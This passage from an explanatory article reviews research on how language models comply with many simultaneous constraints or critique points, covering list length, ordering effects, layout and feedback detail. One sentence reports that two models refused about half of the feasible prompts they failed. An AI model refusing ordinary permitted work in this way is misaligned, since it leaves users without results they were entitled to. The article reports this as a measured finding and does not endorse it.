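Harada and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier on simple constraints. Vasileva (2026) tested newer models on harder constraints in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. She gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, between one and twelve constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types. Some were ordinary, such as including a required word or a bulleted list. Others were more like puzzles, such as never using a certain letter or writing a sentence that correctly states its own length. Programs made all 369,753 checks.

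Averaged over the models, the share of constraints met falls smoothly with the number of constraints k:

share of constraints met = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added constraint reduces the rate at which models meet individual constraints to 92.2 per cent of its previous level. At eight constraints, the models met 40.7 per cent of them individually, but met all eight in only 5.7 per cent of their answers. The share of answers that met every constraint first fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

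In Vasileva's fitted curve, the share of answers that meet every constraint shrinks by roughly 31 per cent with each added constraint. It reaches zero quickly because, as she explains, a product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny. She calls this collapse a phase transition, a term from physics for a sudden change of state, such as water freezing, but the curve contains no sudden change.

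She also reports that failures are nearly independent. For each model, she measured how often pairs of constraints failed together, and the average φ over 601 pairs was 0.067. But the combined results can't be independent. Independence would predict a rate of 0.407⁸, or 0.08 per cent, and the measured rate was 5.7 per cent, about 70 times higher.

Part of the explanation is that even a weak correlation adds up over many constraints. In a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from answer to answer, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of constraints raises the expected share of complete answers from 0.08 to about 0.5 per cent. Most of the rest probably comes from averaging over models with very unequal success rates, the same effect as with the easy and hard drafts above. GPT-5.5 met 79.8 per cent of its constraints over the whole test and Kimi K2.6 met 15.5 per cent,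 so a few strong models produced most of the complete answers. Failures of every constraint at once, such as refusals, also contribute. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the feasible prompts that they failed.

The longest lists come from IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues. As Kutomanov (2026) describes it in *Instruction Capacity*, each model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, and a program checks which words appear. Of the 20 models tested, the best included only 68 per cent of the words when given 500.

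The rate fell in three ways. Some models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly. Others, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, declined linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the steepest drop at the start. No single curve therefore describes how p depends on n. A model of the first kind might show no decline over the number of points in an ordinary critique, while one of the last kind would decline most in that range. At the highest numbers of words, most errors were omissions.

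IFScale measures the share of words included, not the share of reports that include every word, so its 68 per cent corresponds to a per-point fix rate. Even a model that independently missed each word only 1 per cent of the time would include all 500 words in less than 1 per cent of reports (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

### Why the rate falls

One possible cause is conflict between constraints. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute an important part of the decline to the tension and conflict that increase as instructions are added to a prompt. They built a tool that scores the conflict in a prompt and report that the scores explain the performance trends on their benchmark of up to ten instructions.

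Rates fell even in the tests by Harada and colleagues and by Vasileva, which excluded incompatible combinations, so contradictions between constraints can't be the whole cause. Compatible constraints can still make each other harder to satisfy because, as Kutomanov points out, all the constraints in such tests apply to the same text. A text can avoid commas, reach a minimum length and have a fixed number of paragraphs, but each requirement leaves fewer ways to meet the others. Claude's rate on the 79-character limit drops from 97 to 2 per cent, and Kutomanov argues that it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of the drop is due to the model and how much to a harder combined task.

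Vasileva's correlations are evidence against particular constraints interfering with one another. Only one of the 601 pairs had a negative correlation. The pairs that often failed together depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences broke every constraint that involved sentences. However, the correlations only compare constraints within lists of the same length, so they would not show whether longer lists make every constraint slightly harder to satisfy.

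Kutomanov tried to remove crowding. He asked a model to rewrite a text of random nouns by applying rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*" and changing nothing else. Each rule concerns a different word, and none of the replacement words occurs in the original text, so no rule makes another harder to satisfy. Every position has one correct answer, which a program can determine. He ran 2,958 requests, with up to 256 rules each, on one model, GPT-4o mini.

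The success rate still fell as the list of rules grew. Kutomanov reports that each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement (the natural logarithm of successes per failure) by 0.43. This reduces the odds by about a third, so a success rate of 95 per cent would fall to 92.5 per cent after one doubling. The effect was about the same size for every doubling from one rule to 128, after adjustment for the length of the text, the share of words to replace and each rule's place in the list.

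He uses these measurements to calculate the model's instruction capacity, the number of rules it can be given and still make 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. Under the easiest conditions, a short text with few words to replace, GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 or 38 rules, with an uncertainty of about six. When every word needed replacing, it was 18 or 19.

Kutomanov warns that there is no reason to assume other models behave the same way, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. His experiment still shows that p can fall as n grows even when the items don't restrict one another, so crowding isn't the only cause.

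The log-odds scale also allows a rough comparison with the other experiments. Between one constraint and ten, GPT-4o's rate in the test by Harada and colleagues fell by about 0.3 per doubling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 0.1 and Qwen2.5-72B's by nearly 0.6. Vasileva's average over 15 models fell by about 0.4 per doubling between one constraint and eight. The similar size of these declines may be a coincidence, because the tasks have little in common and only Kutomanov separated the length of the list from other factors. But the figures give a range for estimating how much a longer critique might lower the rate of fixing everything.

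### Do these results carry over to critiques?

The same arithmetic applies to critiques, since pⁿ and the two limits hold for any list of items that a revision can fix or miss. It is uncertain whether p, the chance of fixing each point, falls when a critique raises more points, the way it does with more constraints in a prompt.

An early experiment could have answered this question. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) generated sentences with up to ten offensive words and asked models to remove one, two or three of them by name. In their example, the model had to remove *jerk* from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" and leave the other insult in place. A revision counted only if it matched the target sentence exactly, with every named word removed and nothing else changed.

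The largest GPT-3 model succeeded in 38.5 per cent of cases, and the largest InstructGPT model, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, succeeded in 35.6 per cent. None of the smaller models reached 10 per cent.

The paper reports only these overall rates and doesn't break them down by the number of words to remove. The data for that breakdown must have existed, because the published margin of error fits about 1,350 trials, the number needed to test every sentence with each possible number of removals. The models are also so old that the figures are now only of historical interest.

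In the same paper, two of the researchers wrote feedback on summaries of Reddit posts, often with several requests in one comment. They counted how often a revision addressed at least one point, more than one, or all of them. The revision they chose as the most promising of 20 addressed at least one point 72 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for revisions written without the feedback. These categories nearly count partial corrections, but the researchers don't relate them to the length of the feedback.

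The recent revision experiments described earlier also don't test the same model on the same draft with critiques of different lengths, so any estimate for critiques has to come from results on lists of constraints.

There is good reason to apply findings about lists of constraints to critiques, since both place several demands on one text. Kutomanov's task is even closer to revision than the others, because the model starts from an existing text, makes the listed changes and copies the rest. Performance still declined as the list grew longer.

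If the decline he measured held for critiques, the effect would be large. A model might fix a single point 95.6 per cent of the time. If its log-odds of fixing each point fell by 0.43 with each doubling of the number of points, it would fix each of four points 90 per cent of the time and all four 66 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for all four without the decline. With eight points, it would fix all of them 29 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

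The 0.43 comes from a small, old model, and strong models may decline far less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied each constraint 95 per cent of the time when given one constraint and 94 per cent when given five. Critiques are also usually shorter than the lists in these experiments. In Kikuta's mix of chat requests, half ask for one change and a third ask for two. If the rest asked for exactly three, a model that made each change correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, however many were requested, would fully satisfy about 93 per cent of the requests. A model at 77.9 per cent would fully satisfy about 67 per cent. In chat, then, the success rate on a single point probably matters more than any decline as the number of points grows.

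Points also differ from constraints in where they apply. Many points concern one place in the draft, such as a wrong date, and fixing one doesn't make the others harder. These resemble Kutomanov's word replacements, dozens of which GPT-4o mini could handle at once. Other points concern the whole text, such as its tone or length, and these can interfere with one another as constraints do. Each added point should therefore reduce the chance of fixing everything less in a critique made up of local corrections than in one that asks for a shorter, friendlier and more detailed version. None of the experiments above tests this prediction.

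Having a draft could make a revision either easier or harder than a first attempt. A model can meet many of the old requirements by copying the draft, so the eight requirements on the library notice were probably easier to satisfy together than eight constraints on a text written from scratch. But copying can fail. In about a third of Kutomanov's requests, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text, skipped or merged lines, or stopped early. These failures became more likely as the text got longer and the share of words to replace increased, but not as the number of rules increased. A critique that calls for changes throughout a long document may therefore cause regressions even if it has only a few points.

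The points in a critique are probably harder to satisfy, on average, than the constraints in an experiment. Experiments mix easy and hard constraints, whereas some points in a critique repeat demands that the model has just failed to meet. Other points are new requests, such as the online renewals.

Vasileva's experiments suggest that such failures tend to recur. She gave three models five separate attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. The best improvement was 22 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if failures were independent across attempts. The models often failed on the same prompts each time. A critique at least gives the model information about what went wrong, which those repeated attempts lacked. Still, the model's success rate on the points of a critique may start lower than its rate on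 constraints in general.

Vasileva also asked three models to check and revise their own finished answers. The share of answers that met every constraint didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7, but it rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Elder and colleagues report that their own method of correcting finished answers raised the share of instructions followed by up to seven points with two instructions and by up to four with ten. This is consistent with correction getting harder as lists grow, although these figures are the largest gains, not averages. Neither experiment used feedback from a user who knew what was wrong.

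The chance of fixing every point is lowest for long reviews, even if p, the chance of fixing each point, stays the same. If improvements were independent, a revision at the 47 per cent improvement rate in *LLM-REVal* would improve on all of a paper's eight or so complaints about once in 400 attempts. Under the same assumption, a model that fixed 90 per cent of the points would fix all eight in only 43 per cent of its revisions, and it would need a rate of almost 99 per cent to do so nine times out of ten.

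## Are the points listed first more likely to be fixed?

The calculations so far ignore the order of points in the critique. If models are more likely to fix the points they read first, a critic could improve the odds for the most important point by putting it first, and points near the end of a long critique would more often go unfixed. Psychologists call better recall of early items a primacy effect and better recall of late items a recency effect. Language model researchers use the same terms for better compliance with items that come early or late in a list.

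Most of the evidence comes from prompts that list constraints, but one experiment with summaries tests the order of feedback on a draft. Position is easy to confuse with difficulty. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 included 92 per cent of ordinary required words in its sentences but only 58 per cent of compound words such as "jellyfish". If the compound words happened to come last in the lists, GPT-4 would seem to neglect later items. A fair test therefore has to shuffle the items so that easy and hard ones appear equally often in every position.

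### Required words

In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write sentences containing 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 given words. For each list length, they drew 100 sets of words, shuffled their order and repeated the test 20 times. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13b included early words more often, whereas LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b included late words more often. The two LLaMA2 models differ mainly in size, so even closely related models can have opposite biases.

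The result for LLaMA3-8b is doubtful because the paper lists the model among those that favour late words, but describes a graph of the same model's results in which the rate falls from the first position to the last. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment now matters mainly as early evidence that the direction of the bias depends on the model.

The case for early items rests more on IFScale, the benchmark with up to 500 required words. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, ran models mostly from 2024 and 2025 on five random samples of words at each length. They divided every list into thirds and calculated

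primacy ratio = error rate in the last third / error rate in the first third

A ratio above 1 means that the model missed late words more often than early ones. The ratio was close to 1 for the shortest lists, peaked at 150 to 200 words, and then fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models above 300 words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude that models favour early instructions most when they begin to struggle, and that putting important instructions first may help until the list becomes extremely long.

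The ratio is not very informative for the shortest and longest lists. With ten words and five runs, each third contains about 17 words per model. A model that misses 5 per cent of them makes fewer than one error per third, so a modest bias in any one model would be undetectable. In very long lists the ratio has a ceiling, because the error rate in the last third can't exceed 100 per cent. A model that already misses 70 per cent of the first third can't have a ratio above 1.43, however strongly it favours early words. This ceiling explains some of the levelling-off above 300 words.

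The peak has probably also moved. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post by a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a 2026 rerun of IFScale in which newer models followed far more instructions than those of 2025. If the bias appears when a model starts to struggle, it should now appear in longer lists. Whether or not the peak has moved, a critique of ten points is far below it.

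### Putting the hard constraints first

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) systematically reordered constraints. They combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven constraints each and put every set into 12 orders, for a total of 24,000 prompts. They also ran a version with nine constraints. The six models, all from 2023 and 2024, included Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of LLaMA3.

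The researchers ranked the types of constraint by how often models failed them in the test prompts. They then scored each order by how closely it ran from hard to easy, using an index they call CDDI:

CDDI = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of constraints and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form. C is the number of pairs in which the harder constraint comes first, and D is the number in which the easier one comes first. The index is 1 when the constraints are listed from hardest to easiest and −1 when they are listed from easiest to hardest.

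The library manager's critique, for example, raised the date first, then the length, the tone and the renewals. In the ten invented revisions, the length was the hardest point to fix, followed by the renewals, the date and the tone. Of the six pairs, three have the harder point first (length before tone, length before renewals, date before tone) and three have the easier one first. The critique's CDDI is therefore (3 − 3)/6 = 0, halfway between the extremes.

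Most of the models did better as the index rose. Zeng and colleagues give full figures for LLaMA3-8B with seven constraints, both in a single prompt and in a conversation where the user states the task and then adds the constraints turn by turn. They scored only the final answer in each conversation.

| LLaMA3-8B, share met | One prompt, easy to hard | One prompt, hard to easy | Turn by turn, easy to hard | Turn by turn, hard to easy |
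|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints, average | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |
| Every constraint in the answer | 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language of the answer | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Prescribed opening or ending | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |

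In a single prompt, the best order beat the worst by nearly eight percentage points per constraint. Chance can't easily explain this gap, because three runs with different orders but the same index differed by only 1.4 points. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B was about five points. The share of answers that met every constraint also rose, but only from 2.0 to 3.5 per cent.

Results for individual constraints suggest that hard-to-easy order raised the average because the hard constraints gained more than the easy ones lost. The researchers ranked length, language and comma rules as the hardest types, and rules about required content and about how a response starts or ends as the easiest. In a single prompt, the language and comma rules gained 39 and 30 points when they moved to the front, while the two easiest types lost six or seven points when they moved to the back. This looks like a primacy effect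 that is much larger for some constraints than for others.

The turn-by-turn results look more like a recency effect. LLaMA3-8B met the content requirements 17 per cent of the time when they came early in the conversation and 87 per cent when they came late. Apparently the model often dropped a postscript or placeholder when it rewrote the answer to meet a later constraint. Hard-to-easy order helped in both settings, but probably for different reasons.

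Zeng and colleagues link the benefit of this order to how much weight the model gives the constraints as it writes. The experiment can't isolate the effect of position, because every change in the order also changed which constraints were next to each other. The researchers also had to know in advance which constraints were hard, and a user writing a critique usually has to guess.

### Longer lists, newer models

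*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) found that some models follow later constraints more often. The study gave seven models 4,000 prompts for business texts such as marketing emails and memos, each with 1 to 20 constraints in shuffled order. The constraints resemble an editor's requests, such as short paragraphs, a set tone or evidence for every claim. Programs checked some of them and a judge model checked the rest.

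The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on late ones. Purpura and colleagues suggest that the second group might all use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network processes each token. They can't check this because Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' designs.

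The way position was measured complicates these findings. The rate for position p is the share of constraints followed at that position in all prompts with at least p constraints, so position 1 averages over lists of every length, while position 20 occurs only in the longest. Suppose a model follows 95 per cent of constraints in a list of one and loses one percentage point for every constraint added, regardless of position. Its rate would be 85.5 per cent at position 1 and 76 per cent at position 20, even though order had no effect.

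Some of the preference for early constraints in the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models could be an artefact of this kind, because most models complied less when lists exceeded 15 constraints. The same distortion would weaken a preference for late constraints, so it can't explain the one in Claude, Gemini and Mixtral, which may be even stronger than the published curves indicate.

In the Claude and Gemini results, compliance jumped at position 19 and dropped abruptly at position 20, probably because of which constraints happened to land in those two positions. Only about 200 prompts had 20 constraints, and the researchers balanced the mix of constraints across positions only approximately. The mix matters because Gemini's success ranged from 42 per cent on one type of constraint to 100 per cent on others.

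Position seems to matter less in shorter lists. Elder and colleagues looked for a "lost in the middle" effect, which earlier research had found in long documents, where models use information at the beginning and end better than information in the middle. They shuffled lists of ten instructions and made shorter versions by removing some at random. They found no consistent relationship between position and compliance, and models generally followed the middle instructions at least as often as the first or last.

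Three of their five models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, also appear in the study by Purpura and colleagues, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain why the two results disagree. Purpura and colleagues also used lists twice as long and a measure that mixes position with length. Individual models could still be biased even if the bias isn't consistent across models. One could favour early instructions and another late ones, as Li and colleagues reported.

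The most relevant evidence on current models comes from Vasileva, who shuffled her lists of up to twelve constraints and correlated each constraint's position with whether the answer met it. The average size of the correlation was 0.029, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

In Vasileva's results, models meet 41 per cent of constraints on average when a list has eight. At that rate, a correlation of 0.029 would correspond to a difference of about four percentage points between the first place and the last. The true difference is probably smaller, because Vasileva averaged the sizes of the correlations without their signs, so chance fluctuations add to the average instead of cancelling out. She concludes that no arrangement of constraints prevents the collapse in the share of answers that meet them all.

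### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Items in the list | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5, up to 2024 | 3–20 words | Shuffled | Early words favoured by some models, late words by others |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | 20, mostly 2024–2025 | 10–500 words | Random samples of words | Little bias in short lists, most at 150–200 words |
| Zeng and colleagues | 6, 2023–2024 | 7 or 9 constraints | Set by difficulty | Hard-to-easy order better by up to 8 points in one prompt |
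| Elder and colleagues | 5, 2023–2024 | 2–10 instructions | Shuffled | No consistent effect |
| Purpura and colleagues | 7, 2023–2025 | 1–20 constraints | Shuffled | Early constraints favoured by some models, late ones by others |
| Vasileva | 15, mostly 2025–2026 | 1–12 constraints | Shuffled | Almost no effect |

List length accounts for part of the disagreement. IFScale found its large advantage for early items in lists of more than a hundred words, while the two studies limited to shuffled lists of at most ten or twelve constraints found little or no advantage. The direction of the bias also varies between models, so an average over many models can be close to zero even if several of them have a clear bias. Opposite biases wouldn't cancel out in Vasileva's figure if she calculated the correlations separately for each model, because she ignored their signs.

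Zeng and colleagues could find an advantage that shuffled lists conceal because constraints differ in difficulty. In their single prompts, an early place helped the language rule a great deal but mattered little for the length limit. Shuffling gives each type of constraint a mix of good and bad places, so the average effect of position is small. Sorting the list by difficulty gives the best places to the constraints that benefit most from them. Vasileva didn't test such an order, so her result doesn't refute the claim that it helps, although her newer models may well be less sensitive to it than LLaMA3-8B.

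### Shuffling the feedback on a draft

In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to revise document summaries in response to feedback on their faithfulness (no factual errors), completeness (coverage of the key facts) and conciseness (no unnecessary detail). The feedback marks sentences to correct or shorten and lists missing facts, so it can contain several points on each of these qualities.

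They then changed the order of the three kinds of feedback. In one arrangement, the order was random for every summary. In the other three, a particular kind always came last, and the other two were shuffled before it. GPT-4o scored the revised summaries on each quality. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest score over the four arrangements, with all feedback in a single prompt.

| Model that revised the summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
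|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B without special training | 81.9–83.8 | 59.8–61.3 | 83.8–85.1 |
| ReFeed, trained on feedback in a fixed order | 82.7–84.2 | 60.1–61.6 | 84.2–85.2 |
| ReFeed, trained on feedback in shuffled order | 83.4–84.3 | 62.4–62.9 | 84.2–84.6 |

Without special training, changing the order of the feedback changed each score by less than two points. Revising with the feedback had a much larger effect, raising the summaries' completeness score from 46.4 to about 60. Each quality scored at most half a point higher when its feedback came last than it did on average in the other two fixed orders. Training on shuffled feedback reduced the differences between orders to 0.9 points or less.

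Order mattered more when the model handled the three kinds of feedback in separate revisions. Completeness then varied by 7.9 points depending on the order if each revision started a new session, and by 4.8 points if the model could see the earlier steps. This differs from the effect of a point's position within one message, because the order of separate revisions determines which one comes last and can undo the others.

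Yun and colleagues tested the effect of order on actual revisions, but they moved whole blocks of feedback and scored the quality of the resulting summary, so they didn't measure how often each point was fixed. When a block came last in the prompt, the model might have missed one of its points without much effect on the score. They also used only one model, a small one from 2024, and only three blocks, too few to show an effect that appears only in long lists.

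### What to expect from a critique of three to ten points

Order alone should have little effect on which points get fixed. The shuffled tests with up to twelve constraints suggest a difference of a few percentage points between the first position and the last, and the summary experiment found a difference of less than two points. Small models from 2024 scored up to eight points higher per constraint when the constraints ran from hard to easy, but only compared with the worst order, and most critiques fall somewhere between the two. Some Claude and Gemini models may do slightly better on the last item than on the first.

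Even a consistent bias toward the points listed first would mostly change which points go unfixed, with little effect on how often the model fixes all of them. For example, if a model fixes four points independently at rates of 50, 80, 90 and 95 per cent, it fixes everything in 34 per cent of its revisions. If being listed first adds three percentage points to a point's rate, second adds one, third subtracts one and last subtracts three, the model fixes everything in 35 per cent of its revisions with the hardest point first and 33 per cent with the easiest first. Listing the hardest point first helps more because adding three percentage points to a rate of 50 per cent multiplies the chance of fixing everything by 1.06, while adding them to a rate of 95 per cent multiplies it by only 1.03.

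When models keep fixing the opening points of a critique and missing the later ones, the cause may be something other than position. People don't order their points at random. A reviewer might open with a clear factual error and finish with a vague wish for more depth, and a model would probably fix the error more often wherever it appeared. Sending the same critique in its original and reversed order, several times each, would show whether position matters.

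## Do the wording and layout of the critique change how many points get fixed?

A critic can present the same points in the same order in different ways. The library manager could number the four points or run them together, could say only that the date is wrong or also give the correct one, and could end with a reminder to deal with everything. Several experiments have varied the content of critiques directly, but most of the evidence on layout and repetition comes from studies of lists of instructions.

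### Numbered lists, prose and tables

In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once. Every list included the same five rules, which set the word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Each list came in four layouts: markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullets), plain text, running prose, and a table. A program checked every rule in 4,800 essays.

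The table shows how often the models obeyed every rule, averaged over the layouts. The last two columns show how many percentage points markdown added to the share of individual rules obeyed, compared with plain text.

| Model | Every rule, of 10 | Every rule, of 20 | Every rule, of 40 | Markdown's lead, 10 rules | Markdown's lead, 40 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
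| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | +2.3 | +1.6 |

Increasing the number of rules from 10 to 40 cut the share of perfect essays by 49 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model. At 80 rules the share was below 2 per cent for every model, and no layout prevented the drop. Choosing markdown or plain text usually changed the share of rules obeyed by about two points or less, and the better layout differed between models. Qwen 35B did worse with markdown at five of the six list lengths, by 4.8 points at 160 rules.

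Despite these small gaps, layout could still have a useful effect on short lists, because a small gain on each rule compounds across the list. All five models did slightly better with markdown at ten rules. But Eliav had only 40 essays, or 400 rule checks, per model and layout at that length, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of up to three percentage points. He tested no list shorter than ten rules, which is already long for a critique.

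Gemini Flash's compliance rate was 18.1 points lower when 40 rules were written in prose than when they were in plain text, while the other four models' rates changed by no more than a point. Many of Gemini Flash's failed answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its private check of the rules. Averaging over models would hide this kind of failure, so developers who send critiques automatically have reason to test their layout on the model they use.

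Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message. At 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules obeyed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Most critiques come from the user, so this choice doesn't arise for them.

*Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the layout of critiques. Seven open models of modest size (roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters) translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records. An evaluator model scored each translation and commented on it. Another model then rewrote the comments in several styles and was told to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The original translator revised its draft using each version of the comments.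 xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored the revisions, and the figures below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

Revisions scored 76.88 on xCOMET when the evaluator wrote its comments in labelled fields and 76.30 when it wrote them in a neutral tone. This is weak support for labelled fields. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.05 to 1.08 points, barely excluding zero. A neutral tone is also not the same as continuous prose, and xCOMET rates a whole translation without counting the points the revision fixed.

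No published experiment seems to have given a model the same points as a numbered list and as a paragraph, and counted the fixes. Eliav's result may also understate how much a list can help with a real critique. His rules were explicit demands in every layout, whereas people who write prose often combine requests or leave them partly unstated. The library manager, for example, put the length and the tone into one sentence. Numbering would have forced the manager to separate them, and that might help even if the numerals themselves have no effect.

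### Naming the problem and supplying the remedy

Lee and colleagues tested whether models need corrections or only need to know what a good answer contains. In a variant of their guided test, the model saw the complete checklist instead of only the items its answer had failed, and had to work out what to change. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every item on the checklist.

| Model | What it saw | First answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
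|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complete checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed items only | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Nothing | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Complete checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Failed items only | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

After one revision, the complete checklist had helped almost as much as a list of the failures, and slightly more for Llama. After that, models given only the checklist barely improved, while those given a new list of failures each time kept fixing them.

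The test doesn't cleanly separate the problem from the remedy, because a checklist item can contain the correction. "Does the notice say that the library reopens on Tuesday 11 March?" supplies the date, whereas "Is the reopening date right?" does not. Lee and colleagues derived most of their checklists from reference answers, so some items probably included the correction. The single-flaw test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues did separate the two, and the remedy helped the small model considerably more than the large one.

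*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on 572 faulty Python functions. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made one attempt to repair each function. A repair counted as successful if the new code passed its tests.

| Feedback | What the model received | Functions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Informed review, test results, warnings and bare verdict together | 63.6% |
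| Informed review | Comments by a language model that had seen the correct code | 62.9% |
| Test results | Failed tests and the expected results | 57.9% |
| Bare verdict | A statement that the code is wrong and a request to fix it | 53.1% |
| Warnings | Output of a tool that inspects code without running it | 49.2% |
| Uninformed review | Comments by a language model that had not seen the correct code | 48.8% |

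The informed review did almost ten points better than the bare verdict, and the uninformed review did four points worse. Plausible but mistaken advice can therefore be worse than none. In one of the paper's cases, a function failed because it passed too many arguments to another. The uninformed reviewer suggested several improvements elsewhere, and the model added error handling but left the fault in place. Yen and colleagues also found that results depended on the critic's knowledge when they compared critics with and without the grading rubric.

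Guessing at causes in a critique is risky because users usually know what they want but may not know why the draft lacks it. "The total is wrong for orders over 100 euros" is true even if the user has no idea where the error is, while "the rounding is wrong" may send the model to the wrong line. Dai and colleagues didn't compare these two kinds of complaint, so this is an inference from the poor results of the uninformed reviewer.

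Adding the other feedback to the informed review raised the overall score by less than a percentage point. On 178 functions from real software projects, the score fell from 58.4 to 56.4 per cent, and the researchers suggest that long, mixed feedback may dilute the important part. A difference that small could also be chance, and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, did equally well with and without the added feedback. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the problems raised in the feedback each revision fixed, because it records only whether a function passes its tests.

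### Short comments and long explanations

A critique that names a problem and its remedy can also give reasons, evidence and qualifications. Liu and colleagues compared short and detailed versions of each comment, both with the same score, main issue and recommendation. In one pair, the short comment on a German sentence about heart disease named two mistranslated phrases and asked the translator to revise them. The detailed comment also explained how each phrase changed the meaning and said that the translation conveyed the main idea.

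Revisions based on the short comments scored 83.30 on average, and those based on the detailed comments scored 80.67. The short comments led to higher scores in all 42 combinations of translator and language pair, and also on a second automatic measure applied to a sample of 1,008 cases. However, the original translations in the full collection averaged 83.46, so neither kind of feedback clearly improved the drafts on average, and the short comments mainly did less damage. Many of the drafts were already good, and the stronger translators in particular tended to make theirs worse when they edited them.

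Liu and colleagues suggest that supporting detail may draw the model's attention to several places at once. If so, short comments work partly because the model changes fewer things. The prompt for the short version also told the rewriting model to keep only the points critical to the decision, so it may have removed some secondary points along with the explanations. A translation could then score higher even though the model fixed fewer of the critic's original points. The comparison supports cutting explanations, but a critic who wants every point fixed shouldn't take it as a reason to drop points.

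Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), a blog post by a company that develops AI agents, describes a similar comparison on code. One agent fixed a bug, a second reviewed the change, and a third revised the code in response. The reviser, Claude Opus or the weaker Claude Sonnet, saw either the full review comments, which could exceed 6,000 characters, or summaries of less than 1,000.

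| Reviser | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

These averages come from 64 trials on 16 tasks. If Imbue divided the trials evenly, each row has 16, and one extreme revision accounts for 21 of the 46 lines in Sonnet's average with full comments. Without the largest revision in each row, Sonnet's average would still be higher with full comments (about 26 lines) than with summaries (about 10), but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

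One task provides rare detail about individual points. The reviewer had found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. From the summary, Sonnet fixed all three by changing four lines, and the code still passed 16 of its 17 tests. From the full comments, it restructured eight files, and the code passed only 8 tests. According to Imbue, the long analysis gave Sonnet enough material to devise its own, mistaken solution. The post doesn't say how many of the three problems the larger revision fixed, so even this comparison is more about regressions and over-editing than missed points.

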